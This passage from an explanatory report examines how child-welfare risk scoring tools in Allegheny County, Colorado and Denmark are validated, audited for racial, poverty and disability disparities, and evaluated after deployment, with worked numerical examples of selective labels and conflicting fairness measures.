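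The Danish results show that the same model could have a different AUC in an agency with a different mix of families. With the data open to caseworkers, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.82 among children new to the agency and 0.79 among children with a history, but 0.84 for both groups together. Children with a history were about seven times as likely to enter care (4.73 percent compared with 0.65 percent). When the groups are combined, many of the pairs being compared consist of a removed child with a history and a child with no history who was not removed, and the model ranks most of these pairs correctly from the history alone.

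The outcomes also differ. Removal within four months is closer to the crisis that prompted the call than removal within two years, and much rarer, so a model that predicts it can have a higher AUC but a lower share of correct flags. If Danish agencies flagged the fifth of referrals with the highest scores, they would catch 76 percent of the removals that follow within four months, but only about 13 percent of the flags would be correct. For XGBoost in Allegheny, which has a lower AUC, the share of correct flags is about 32 percent.

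The 2017 county report made a doubtful comparison between the Allegheny tool and the Structured Decision Making checklist used in California. It found that children in the highest of four Allegheny risk groups were 23 times as likely to enter care as those in the lowest, while the ratio for the checklist was 9. However, the California families had all been investigated, were followed for 18 months instead of two years, and had children removed about half as often. A fair comparison would test both tools on the same children and the same outcome.

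### From a ranking to a decision

To estimate how many needless visits a rule would cause, a supervisor needs the removal rate at each score, which an AUC does not provide. The tool that *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested in a Colorado county is closely related to the Allegheny one. It uses a LASSO regression to predict removal within two years and produces a score from 1 to 20. Suppose 1,000 children are spread evenly over the 20 scores and enter care at the rates reported for this tool: under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20.

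| Score | Children | Enter foster care | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 15 | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| 20 | 50 | 24 | 26 |

The model separates the top of the scale from the bottom very well, but a county that investigated every child with the top score of 20 would visit 26 who don't later enter care for every 24 who do. Those odds might justify a visit, but they would be a poor reason to take a child from home without further evidence.

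Most of the increase in risk comes at the highest few scores, so the risk at a score of 15 is less than a third of the risk at 20. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two Allegheny children who both score 19 may differ more in their actual risk than two who score 6 and 10.

Children with lower scores are also removed from their homes. In the developers' figures for the first Allegheny version, the mandatory screen-in group contained 24 percent of referrals and, by a rough calculation, a little over half of the children who entered care within two years. The rest of those children were in groups where the county let its screeners decide whether to screen in the referral.

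### Removal is the agency's own act

The tests so far judge predictions by whether the agency later removed the child. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment, the "oracle test", to identify which concerns about the tool would remain even with perfect predictions of which children will enter foster care. One is that removal isn't the harm the agency is trying to prevent.

Because removal depends on the agency's decisions, a model that predicted it perfectly would also predict the agency's habits, including its mistakes. If investigators were too quick to remove children from parents with an old drug conviction, the model would give such parents high scores, and a test on past records would count those scores as correct. According to research cited in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a worker's opinion of risk may, in some cases, account for most of the variation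 in removals. The paper adds that workers differ widely in how they judge the same risks.

A model that predicts removal can also miss children who are in danger. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that many children at risk do best with help at home. A model trained on removals gives these children low scores because the help kept them out of foster care. If screeners relied on such a model, the agency might mainly investigate families it was going to separate and overlook those it could have helped in other ways.

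The Allegheny developers chose to predict removal from the home because it was common enough to model and at least indicated serious concern. They had also considered deaths and near-fatal injuries, but these were too rare. In records from April 2010 to February 2015, they found only 21 children who had been referred more than 50 days before such an event. They decided against confirmed findings because Pennsylvania has no very meaningful definition of a confirmed neglect referral. Having chosen removal, they had to show that high scores were also associated with harms that don't depend on the agency's decisions.

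### Checking the scores against hospital records

The main evidence for Allegheny is a comparison of risk scores with hospital injuries, which Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein, Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and the pediatrician Rachel Berger published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020. Berger had already helped with an earlier version, which the 2017 county report describes in detail.

For that version, a third party matched the county's referral records to those of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of 64,371 children named in referrals between April 2010 and May 2016, about a quarter had visited the emergency department or been admitted to the hospital. The researchers compared each child's highest removal score with the child's injuries.

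| Type of injury | Children with a score of 1 | Children with a score of 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

The score was strongly related to assault and self-harm but only weakly related to falls, which happen in every kind of home. This contrast between the rows is the best part of the evidence, because all three ratios would be similar if high-scoring children simply went to this hospital more often.

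However, the table does not show how well the scores forecast injuries, because the hospital records began in 2002, eight years before the first referrals, and some injuries came before the score. Doctors must also report suspected abuse, so an injury can lead to a referral and raise later scores. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at children with a referral in the two years before a hospital visit. Their highest scores in that period averaged 15.0 before a visit for assault and 12.0 before one for an accidental fall, so a difference remained but was smaller than in the table.

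The comparison with hospital records has other limits. A child whose parents used another hospital counts as uninjured, and the researchers discarded the 19 percent of hospital records that lacked a diagnosis or admission time. A visit recorded as an assault may have followed a fight between teenagers. Poverty and a violent neighborhood could raise both a child's score and the chance of injury, whatever the parents do. About 97 percent of the children who scored 20 had no recorded visit for assault.

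The evidence on how well the scores predict deaths is limited. According to the 2017 report, 49 percent of referrals linked to a death or near-fatal injury would have fallen in the mandatory screen-in group, but that figure includes children who were referred only because of the incident. The developers could score only 18 referrals made more than 50 days before the incident, and half of those scored 15 or higher.

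Rosholm and colleagues made a similar check with a wider range of outcomes. The odds that a referred child aged 15 or over would face a criminal charge in 2018 were about eight times as high in the top fifth of scores as in the bottom fifth. The odds of being the victim of a crime were about six times as high. The scores also rose with mental illness, damaged teeth and unauthorized absence from school.

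In the most useful part of the Danish check, high scores went with bad outcomes just as strongly among children whose families received no intervention within four months, so the disruption of being taken from home can't explain the whole pattern. Rosholm and colleagues call such correlations necessary but not sufficient, and say they cannot claim that the model predicts maltreatment itself. Their caution seems right for both places. The scores contain information about children's troubles, not just about the agency's habits, but nobody can tell how much of it concerns harm that an investigation would prevent.

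### The families nobody investigated

The other major objection is that the developers trained and tested the model only on families the county had screened in, a problem known as selective labels. Between April 2010 and May 2016, Allegheny County screened out 52 percent of its neglect referrals, and its records don't show what an investigator would have found in those homes.

A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. A county receives referrals about 200 children, half of whom have an earlier referral on file. In each half, the caller describes something alarming for 20 children and something mild for 80, but the database doesn't record which. Screeners investigate every family with an earlier referral, and other families only when the call is alarming.

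If the county investigated everyone, half the children with alarming calls would enter care. Among the mild cases, 8 of the 80 children with an earlier referral and 2 of the 80 without one would also enter care.

| | Would enter care if the county investigated all | Investigated | Entered care, among those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referral (100 children) | 18 (18%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |
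| No earlier referral (100 children) | 12 (12%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |

A model trained on the investigated families would assign a 50 percent risk to a child with no earlier referral, when the true figure is 12 percent. It would also rank the two groups in the wrong order. The usual test would not reveal the problem, because the held-out families come from the same investigated group, where half the children with no earlier referral did enter care. The AUC could look respectable even though relying on the model would send investigators to 80 mild cases that screeners had correctly decided not to investigate.

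In symbols, let *x* stand for the recorded facts about a child. The model estimates the left-hand side of this expression, while the screener needs the right-hand side:

$$P(\text{removed} \mid x,\ \text{investigated}) \neq P(\text{removed if investigated} \mid x)$$

The two are equal only if, among children with the same recorded facts, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the likelihood of removal. That condition is unlikely to hold perfectly, because screeners listen to the caller for clues about that likelihood beyond the recorded facts.

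It is uncertain how badly this affects the real tool. In a preliminary analysis, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the models still performed well for children whom the county had screened out but investigated after another call soon afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but screened-out children about whom nobody called again may be different. The researchers said that considerably more work was needed.

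### Two proposed remedies

Amanda Coston and colleagues, some of whom have worked on the Allegheny data, propose counterfactual prediction. The developer chooses a decision, such as "the county investigates", and estimates the outcome for every child under that decision. Suppose 100 families share the same recorded facts and the county investigated 25 of them. Each of the 25 counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar families that were not investigated. The researchers combine this weighting with a model of the outcome, so the estimate is still sound if one of the two is wrong. They apply the same correction when they test the model, because a corrected model can look worse than an uncorrected one if the test uses only investigated families.

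Weighting investigated families to stand in for those that weren't investigated relies on two assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome. Some families of every kind must also have been investigated, because weighting can't fill in for a kind of family with no investigated cases.

In the example above, the method fails because the database doesn't record whether the call was alarming. Recording it would satisfy the first assumption but violate the second. The county never investigates a mild call about a child with no earlier referral, so it would have no investigated families from which to estimate those children's risk.

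De-Arteaga and colleagues designed their remedy for gaps of this second kind. They first train a model to predict screeners' past decisions. Where that model is confident, they estimate how much each screener's past decisions influenced the prediction. If the prediction depends on many screeners, they infer that screeners consistently agree about such cases. If it depends on one or two, it may reflect only those screeners' habits. They then train the risk model on the screeners' decisions where screeners appear to agree and on the recorded outcomes everywhere else. In the example, once the county records the type of call, the risk model would learn from the screeners' decisions that mild calls about children with no earlier referral are low-risk.

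This also helps when removal is too narrow an outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues found hotline cases that screeners treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. Their method was significantly more precise for these cases.

The drawback of this method is that it treats agreement among screeners as a sign that they are correct. Screeners who share a prejudice will also agree, and the model will then learn the prejudice as if it were expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking whether the decisions differ between demographic groups, but they say this check can't settle the matter because the data contain no record of the truth to compare with the screeners' decisions.

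### When a tool shapes its own data

Once an agency starts using a score, the score can make the problem of selective labels worse. Suppose an investigation would lead to removal for 10 percent of the children in each of two groups, but the model wrongly gives one group higher scores. If screeners then investigate 80 percent of that group and 30 percent of the other, the records will show removals for 8 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. If a developer retrained the model on all referrals, the first group would wrongly appear to be at higher risk.

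The Allegheny developers chose to predict removal partly to weaken this loop, because the screeners who see the score don't decide on removals. If the model had predicted confirmed allegations instead, workers might have confirmed more of the cases it flagged. Training only on investigated families also helps in this example, because the rate among them is 10 percent in both groups.

The model uses earlier referrals and case openings as inputs, so a high score that leads to an investigation can lengthen a family's history and raise its score at the next call. The Danish results suggest that this matters, since a few counts of past agency contact accounted for most of the predictive power. Rosholm and colleagues warn that if a tool influences caseworkers, retraining may make it look more accurate without detecting any more maltreatment.

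The loop can't have affected the first two Allegheny versions much, because the referrals and outcomes used to train them came from before August 2016, when the county began using the tool. Later versions can be trained on older data, which the tool didn't influence but which describes the families and laws of a decade ago, or on newer data, which is current but influenced by the scores. One solution is to withhold the score for a random sample of families and use their outcomes. The Colorado trials created such a group, although they were meant to test whether the tool helped children.

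## Audits of disparities by race, poverty and disability

A model can rank children well on average and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Auditors look for such differences by running a model on old referrals or invented families and comparing the scores. Some also compare screeners' decisions with those that would have followed from the score alone. An auditor needs the model's weights and preferably the records used to derive them, but agencies don't always release both.

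### The household rule in Allegheny

The ACLU and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group published their audit of the Allegheny tool in 2023. The county had given the auditors almost the same 2010–2014 referral records that the developers used to build the tool's second version, and the weights in use in July 2021. The results therefore describe how one past version would have scored families from a decade earlier. The auditors asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none.

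When children were scored one at a time, similar shares of Black and non-Black families had each score, except at 1 and 20. The gap widened under the county's rule of using the highest score in the household. Under the county's protocols, 33 percent of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households.

The ACLU used the county's definition, which counts a household as Black if county records list anyone on the referral as Black. Large households are therefore more likely to count as Black, and they also tend to have higher scores. But size doesn't explain the racial gap in scores, since Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. In referrals with five or more people, the county's rule recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of non-Black households.

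The developers mostly tested the scores of individual children, although screeners see one result for the whole household. The ACLU tested six combinations of score and outcome, such as the highest score in the household paired with the removal of any child in it. The tool often performed best by the developers' method. With household scores, it sometimes had a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate or larger racial gaps.

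The auditors also used the cross-AUC, which compares children of different races. An ordinary AUC for Black children compares them only with each other, but a screener has to choose among families of every race. Suppose a model gives a score of 19 to a Black child who later enters care and 16 to a Black child who does not, and gives 15 and 12 to two white children with the same outcomes. Both groups have a perfect AUC because the model ranks each pair correctly, but it also ranks the Black child who stays home above the white child who enters care. The cross-AUC counts this error, and by that measure the audited tool did significantly worse for Black people.

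The ACLU says it did not intend these measures to settle whether the tool is fair. Labels could differ between groups partly because children in those groups enter care at different rates, and the agency itself brings about removals.

### Records that families cannot change

Some of the model's variables record whether a person was ever in the county jail or ever on juvenile probation. The charge, the verdict and the years since then make no difference to these variables. The ACLU counted how many households in the 2010–2014 referrals had such a record:

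| Anyone in the household was ever | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The version the ACLU tested no longer used some of the benefit variables, so the last row matters mainly for other versions.

The auditors then retrained the model without some of these records. Its AUC was 0.739 with all the records, and 0.737 without either the juvenile probation data or the "ever" variables. Leaving out the probation data would have reduced the share of families with a probation history who received the high-risk label by more than 10 percent.

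The ACLU concludes that keeping these variables is a policy choice, because the model is about as accurate without them. The county said it wanted to base decisions on as much information as possible, and removing variables can change which families score above the threshold even if the AUC stays the same. Still, an AUC difference of 0.002 is a weak reason to count a record against someone for life.

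Removing the "ever" variables narrowed the gap between Black and non-Black referrals of five or more people only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The remaining variables carry much of the same information, which is probably also why the AUC barely changed. The better reason to drop the "ever" variables is that parents cannot change events in their past, such as a jail stay fifteen years ago.

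### Which inputs carry disability

Several variables in the Allegheny model are closely related to disability, though none is called that. The first version and the one in use in 2023 included diagnoses of mental health disorders, some of which count as disabilities under federal law. Some versions also included eligibility for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people who are poor and either disabled or elderly.

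The version the ACLU tested had three variables from behavioral health records. Two recorded whether the alleged victim and the alleged perpetrator had any history of treatment. The third counted the days since a parent last used behavioral health services. Among people who were identical on every other variable in the model, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with a treatment record scored between zero and three points higher. Three points can raise a score from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk protocol. Retraining the model without behavioral health data produced a very similar AUC.

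A treatment record is a rough measure of disability because it covers people who sought help for an addiction or depression and misses parents who paid for private care. HRDAG says the ACLU and the Justice Department were concerned that the tool was flagging parents with disabilities and disproportionately sending their children to foster care. The audit supports the concern about flagging for parents with public treatment records. It measured scores rather than removals, so it can't show whether these parents lost their children more often.

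### If the score had decided alone

The household labels are only recommendations, so the racial gap in actual investigations also depends on staff decisions. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny screeners' decisions with those of a hypothetical system that investigates every referral scoring 15 or more and no others. They used neglect referrals from the tool's first two years and left out families with an open case, for whom the score could make no difference.

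Just before the paper appeared, the county sent the researchers corrected data and advised them to exclude different cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, reran everything. The number of records, each covering one child on one referral, fell from 51,750 to 35,697. These are the shares screened in, with the tool's mandatory group added for comparison:

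| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Mandatory screen-in group only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The racial gap under the score alone would have been two and a half times the gap in the workers' decisions. Workers departed from the score in both directions for both races, so leniency toward Black families does not fully explain the smaller gap. In the original data, they screened out 22.3 percent of Black children and 17.6 percent of white children against the score. They also screened in 13.1 percent of Black children and about 19 percent of white children whom the score would have screened out.

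The comparison involves unequal numbers of investigations, and the correction made the difference larger. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the corrected data, it selects 58 percent of children, while workers screened in about 47 percent of the Black and white children combined. Investigating more families could explain some of the wider racial gap. But the mandatory group contains only 26 percent of the children, and even there the gap is larger than the workers'. With equal numbers of investigations, the algorithm's gap therefore still seems larger than the workers', though probably smaller than 17.9 points.

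The result also comes from the first version of the tool. Later versions might have a smaller gap because they no longer use the re-referral model, which over-represented Black children.

County officials told the Associated Press that workers can always override the tool and called the research "hypothetical", according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's website. The research is hypothetical, and the county has never let the score decide alone. The comparison still matters for policy because some critics fear that an agency short of money will automate the decision, and a rule that made overrides harder would also move decisions closer to the score.

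The tool's defenders also say it should be compared with staff who have no score. Allegheny County reports that, before the tool, screeners rejected 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. If the model sorted those cases by risk, the argument seems circular. The first two rows of the table make the comparison directly for race, and the gap hardly differs between them. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who use a stronger design, find that disparities fell after the county adopted the tool.

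Decisions made without an algorithm also show racial disparities. Economists call a difference in treatment an "unwarranted disparity" if it remains among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found one in foster care, which Black children enter more often than white children with the same potential. This finding supports the developers' point that people are biased too, but it also weakens the case for a model that learns from those people's decisions.

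Cheng and colleagues originally reported that the score alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. The corrected data reversed that finding, with 48.4 percent for the score and 50.4 percent for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Both events depend on what the county actually did, so the accuracy of decisions it never made is partly guesswork. The racial gap in accuracy was more stable, at 13.6 points for the score alone and 5.8 for the workers.

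### Why workers departed from the score

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine call screeners and four supervisors handle referrals, then interviewed them. The researchers showed the workers charts of the racial gap and asked what they thought. The charts covered decisions made three to five years earlier with a different version of the tool, so the workers' answers are better evidence of how they think about the score than of what caused the gap.

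Most screeners said they weighed the whole situation and treated the score as one more piece of information. In one case, a friend had reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, an earlier truancy referral and serious dental problems. The screener would have closed the case if only one or two of these had been present.

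Workers also thought the model gave too little weight to the allegation. One screener took a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, and the family had been reported for something similar before. The tool applied its low-risk label, which the screener decided to override.

Nine of the 13 said the score was too high for families with long public records and too low for those without them. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into a family with a long record after their child's probation hearing. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the screener correctly guessed that the score would be high (it was 20). The screener still wanted to screen the referral out, reasoning that the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

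A worker can use old records without automatically counting them against the family. In a GroupLens blog post with the same title as the paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a coauthor describes a screener who searched a couple's records only for signs of drug use. The screener said that someone's time in prison ten years ago had nothing to do with the present, but the model's "ever in jail" variable doesn't distinguish old jail time from recent jail time.

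Five screeners said they considered how racial bias might have affected the report itself. One thought callers made many baseless reports about Black families. Another was handling the case of a white fifteen-year-old who had not been to the dentist in five years and needed nine root canals. The screener believed the dentist had not reported him because he was white.

Several workers said they never considered race in their decisions, and a supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Cheng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that discussion also helped narrow the gap, since at least two people review each referral and staff often ask colleagues about difficult ones.

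### Poverty and public records

One screener told Cheng and colleagues that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, because the second family sees a private therapist. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks had made the same argument in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). A family with money can pay for therapy, drug treatment or childcare without creating a county record, while a poor family that asks for the same help adds to its file. In a 2018 letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, a critic quoted her conclusion that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting" and added that this could discourage parents from seeking help.

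Eubanks counted a quarter of the tool's variables as direct measures of poverty and another quarter as measures of contact with child welfare or juvenile justice, according to *Pittsburgh misuses big data to target poor children for foster care* (2018), an opinion piece in Youth Today. These counts don't show how much each variable affects the score, or in which direction. At the time, the county would not give Eubanks the weights.

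After *Wired* published an excerpt from the book, the county replied that public benefits do not always raise a score. It said that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families without benefits. Eubanks (2018) answered that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent. That doesn't quite follow, because some families' scores may not have changed.

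More importantly, the county and Eubanks were answering different questions. Suppose, with invented weights, that a benefits record lowers a family's total by 0.1 and a record of public therapy raises it by 0.3. A family on benefits then scores lower than an otherwise identical family without them, as the county said. But if families on benefits usually have a public therapy record and better-off families usually don't, the typical family on benefits still scores higher than the typical better-off family, as Eubanks said.

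Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor," but said the data could still help protect children. The strength of that defense depends on how much protection the extra records provide, and the ACLU's retraining suggests that some of them add very little.

Eubanks also objected that, by the county's own account, 30 percent of the cases the tool classified as highest risk turned out to be baseless. That is a lot of needless investigations, especially when investigation is the default. The rate may still be better than usual, since agencies nationally fail to substantiate the allegations for more than half of the children they investigate or assess, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

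There is less data on class than on race. Neither the ACLU nor Cheng and colleagues compared scores or errors by family income. The ACLU did find that 80 percent of non-Black households and 97 percent of Black ones had been eligible for benefits, which shows how common poverty is among referred families if eligibility is a fair measure of it. Eligibility this common can do little to distinguish one referral from another. Much of the effect of poverty probably comes earlier, when people decide whom to report. In the Colorado county they studied, Grimon and Mills found no evidence of disparities by socioeconomic status in workers' decisions about which referrals to screen in.

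### Why fairness measures conflict

These studies define equal treatment in different ways. Cheng and colleagues mainly compare the share of each group that the county investigates. The ACLU compares false positive rates, among other measures. A defender of a tool may prefer to compare positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome occurs. A tool usually can't equalize all three across groups, because the measures are mathematically related.

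Let *p* be the base rate in a group, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of *N* children, *pN* have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* children without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

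$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose half of a tool's flags are correct in both of two groups, and it misses 40 percent of the children who enter care in each. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 20 and 10 percent. With 1,000 children in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Enter care | 200 | 100 |
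| Flagged correctly | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 120 | 60 |
| Do not enter care | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 12% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but among families whose child would never have entered care, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

The county could try to fix this by flagging fewer families in group A. But if it lowered the group's false positive rate to 6.7 percent and half of the flags were still correct, it would miss 73 percent of the group's children who enter care, instead of 40 percent. It could also flag more families in group B. But if it raised that group's false positive rate to 15 percent and still missed 40 percent of the children who enter care, only 31 percent of the group's flags would be correct. The conflict remains unless the base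 rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives or no false negatives.

In child protection, the base rate is also open to dispute, because these tools predict removal rather than harm. If the base rate measured harm, a county might reasonably accept unequal false positive rates to protect more children in the group at greater risk. But group A's removal rate may be higher partly because the agency removes its children more readily. Suppose 50 of the 120 correctly flagged children in group A would have stayed home had they been in group B. By the standard the agency applies to group B, only 70 of the 240 flags, or 29 percent, were correct. The usual test would still put the figure at 50 percent in both groups.

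Neither a calibrated score nor a gap in labels can settle the argument about race until someone estimates how much of the difference in removals is unwarranted.

### Models that read case notes

Most tools use tables of dates, counts and codes, but agencies also have millions of pages of notes. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, studied 3.1 million notes that staff and service providers in one unnamed American county wrote between about 2010 and November 2020. The group included Alexandra Chouldechova and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who have both worked on the Allegheny tool.

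Notes about Black and white families differed in content and style. Words such as "belt", "bus" and "shelter" were more common in referrals about Black families, while "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist" were more common in those about white families. Some of this probably reflects different reasons for referral. But writers also used "whooped" instead of "spanked" more often for Black families, often because they were repeating the family's own words. A model could learn to treat such words as signals of race. The amount of text did not differ consistently, since referrals about Black families had more words on average but open cases about white families had more words per day.

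When the researchers added the notes to an existing risk model, they found little evidence that racial bias got worse. The existing model may already have been biased, so the finding does not show that the new model was free of bias.

The problem was clearer in programs that pick out names in a text, which look less controversial but were consistently less fair across racial groups. The researchers also found possible bias in programs that work out which words refer to the same person. An agency might use such software to search a long file for relatives who could take in a child. If the program missed a Black grandmother's name, the child might be placed with strangers, and there would be no risk score for anyone to question.

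### A Danish formula that depends on age

Disparities can also come from a variable that everyone can see. A Danish research team, inspired by the Allegheny tool, built a model called Decision Support. Two municipalities piloted it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the model's weights through a freedom of information request for their audit, *Failing Our Youngest*. The developers declined to share their code or test results, and the auditors had no access to the training data.

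The model adds up nine variables and converts the total into a score from 1 to 10. Age has the largest standardized weight. Each year adds about 0.011 to the total, while an ordinary new report adds about 0.044, so one report counts for about as much as four birthdays. Hansen and colleagues ran invented children through the formula:

| Child | Score |
|---|---|
| Newborn, no reports | 1 |
| Newborn, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 6 |
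| Age 12, one report of something less serious, such as missing school | 7 |
| Age 17, no reports | 8 |

The tool would never score the last child in practice, because agencies score only children whom someone has reported. The comparison between the newborn and the 12-year-old is more worrying, since a baby depends completely on its parents. In the pilot, the tool gave a 2-year-old referred for suspected neglect a score of 1. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating. Another worker raised the rating of a 16-year-old reported for a crime from 4 to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Workers changed their ratings in 21 percent of cases.

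The age effect probably came from the outcome the developers chose. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the child entered care, someone made another serious report, or the municipality began a preventive measure. Danish agencies receive more reports about older children and place more of them in care. A model that predicts what agencies do will therefore give teenagers higher risk scores, even if babies are in greater danger. Hansen and colleagues didn't have the records, so they could show how the formula treats age but not how many children it scored wrongly.

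The auditors expect the same choice of outcome to raise poorer families' scores, but they could not test this directly. Preventive measures can include practical help at home, which richer parents buy privately. Municipalities with more poverty also tended to use more of these measures, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

Some of their technical criticisms carry less weight. For example, they object that the developers standardized the variables before separating the training and test data. That is a mistake, but with about 120,000 reports the averages would hardly change if calculated from the training data alone, so it can't have inflated the results by much.

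The developers have since built a new version, which they say is not biased by gender or ethnicity. Hansen and colleagues found no evidence for that claim in the documents they saw. In those documents, the developers acknowledge that predictions differ greatly by social class. The developers put their next pilot on hold after legal experts questioned whether testing on real cases was lawful.

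## Before-and-after studies of tools in use

A before-and-after study compares what happened to families before and after staff started receiving scores, so it measures the combined effect of the tool, the people who use it and the rules around it. Most of the audits estimate what a model would do by itself.

### What the comparison assumes

Suppose a county screens in 50 percent of Black referrals and 40 percent of white referrals before it adopts a tool, and 45 percent and 41 percent afterwards. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4. Crediting the tool with that 6-point drop assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed at 10. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, meaning that without the tool, both groups' rates would have risen or fallen by the same amount.

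Researchers can't test the assumption directly, because they can't observe the same county without the tool. They can check whether the gap was steady in earlier years, but a steady gap doesn't rule out that something else changed in the month the tool launched.

Abuse referrals can serve as a comparison group because the county investigates all of them, whatever the score. If the racial gap in removals fell by 3 points for neglect referrals and by 1 point for abuse referrals, a researcher would attribute the 2-point difference to the tool. This estimate is valid only if any other changes affected both kinds of referral equally.

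### The county's first evaluation

Allegheny County hired a Stanford University team to evaluate the tool and decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They left out the first four months after the launch, when the software produced a score only if the county already had a record of a child named in the call. That rule left many babies without a score even though their parents had long records.

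The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator opened a case or if someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Investigators don't see the score, so it couldn't influence whether they opened a case. But a second report doesn't prove that a decision not to investigate was wrong. Two-thirds of the children whom the evaluators counted as wrongly screened out were Black, and the county acknowledges that biased reporting could affect this measure.

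By these measures, decisions to investigate became more accurate for both Black and white children, and decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate. The increase in repeat reports was mostly among children aged four to six. Staff had previously visited every household with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate, but at the launch the county limited this rule to children under four. The worse results for children aged four to six may therefore come from the end of these visits.

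Rule changes could also have contributed to the favorable results. At the same time, screeners began recommending a decision to their supervisors, whereas before they had mainly gathered information.

The tool made little difference to the workload. The share of referrals that the county investigated had been falling as a new state law brought in more calls. The decline largely stopped after the launch, though the average share was still lower than before. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that wants fewer removals, said the tool drew more families into the system and complained that the evaluation ignored a spike in foster care entries. The tool led the county to investigate more families only if the decline would otherwise have continued, and the data can't show whether it would have.

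Investigators had opened cases for a larger share of the Black children they investigated than of the white children. That gap narrowed, mostly because they opened more cases for white children. The gain in accuracy faded somewhat, and it lasted longer for white children than for Black children.

Staff often disregarded the score. Up to November 2018, the county screened in only 61 percent of the referrals in the "mandatory" group, compared with 31 percent of those it classed as low-risk. The evaluators found no improvement in consistency among 11 busy screeners, but they could have detected only a large improvement.

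The evaluators concluded that the tool and its policies moderately improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate and slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions not to. They found no large or consistent differences between racial groups. The county's summary is more positive and reports no evidence of unintended adverse effects, although it also describes the rise in repeat reports.

### The second evaluation

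The Stanford team later studied about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021, under a newer version of the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarizes the results.

In the later evaluation, the chance that an investigated child had a case opened fell by 20 percent. The county attributes the decline to other policy changes, because the chance also fell by 18 percent for abuse referrals, which the score can't affect. Without that comparison, the decline would suggest that the tool was sending investigators to families who didn't need help. The first evaluation's good result on case openings came from trends over time, so a policy change could have influenced it too.

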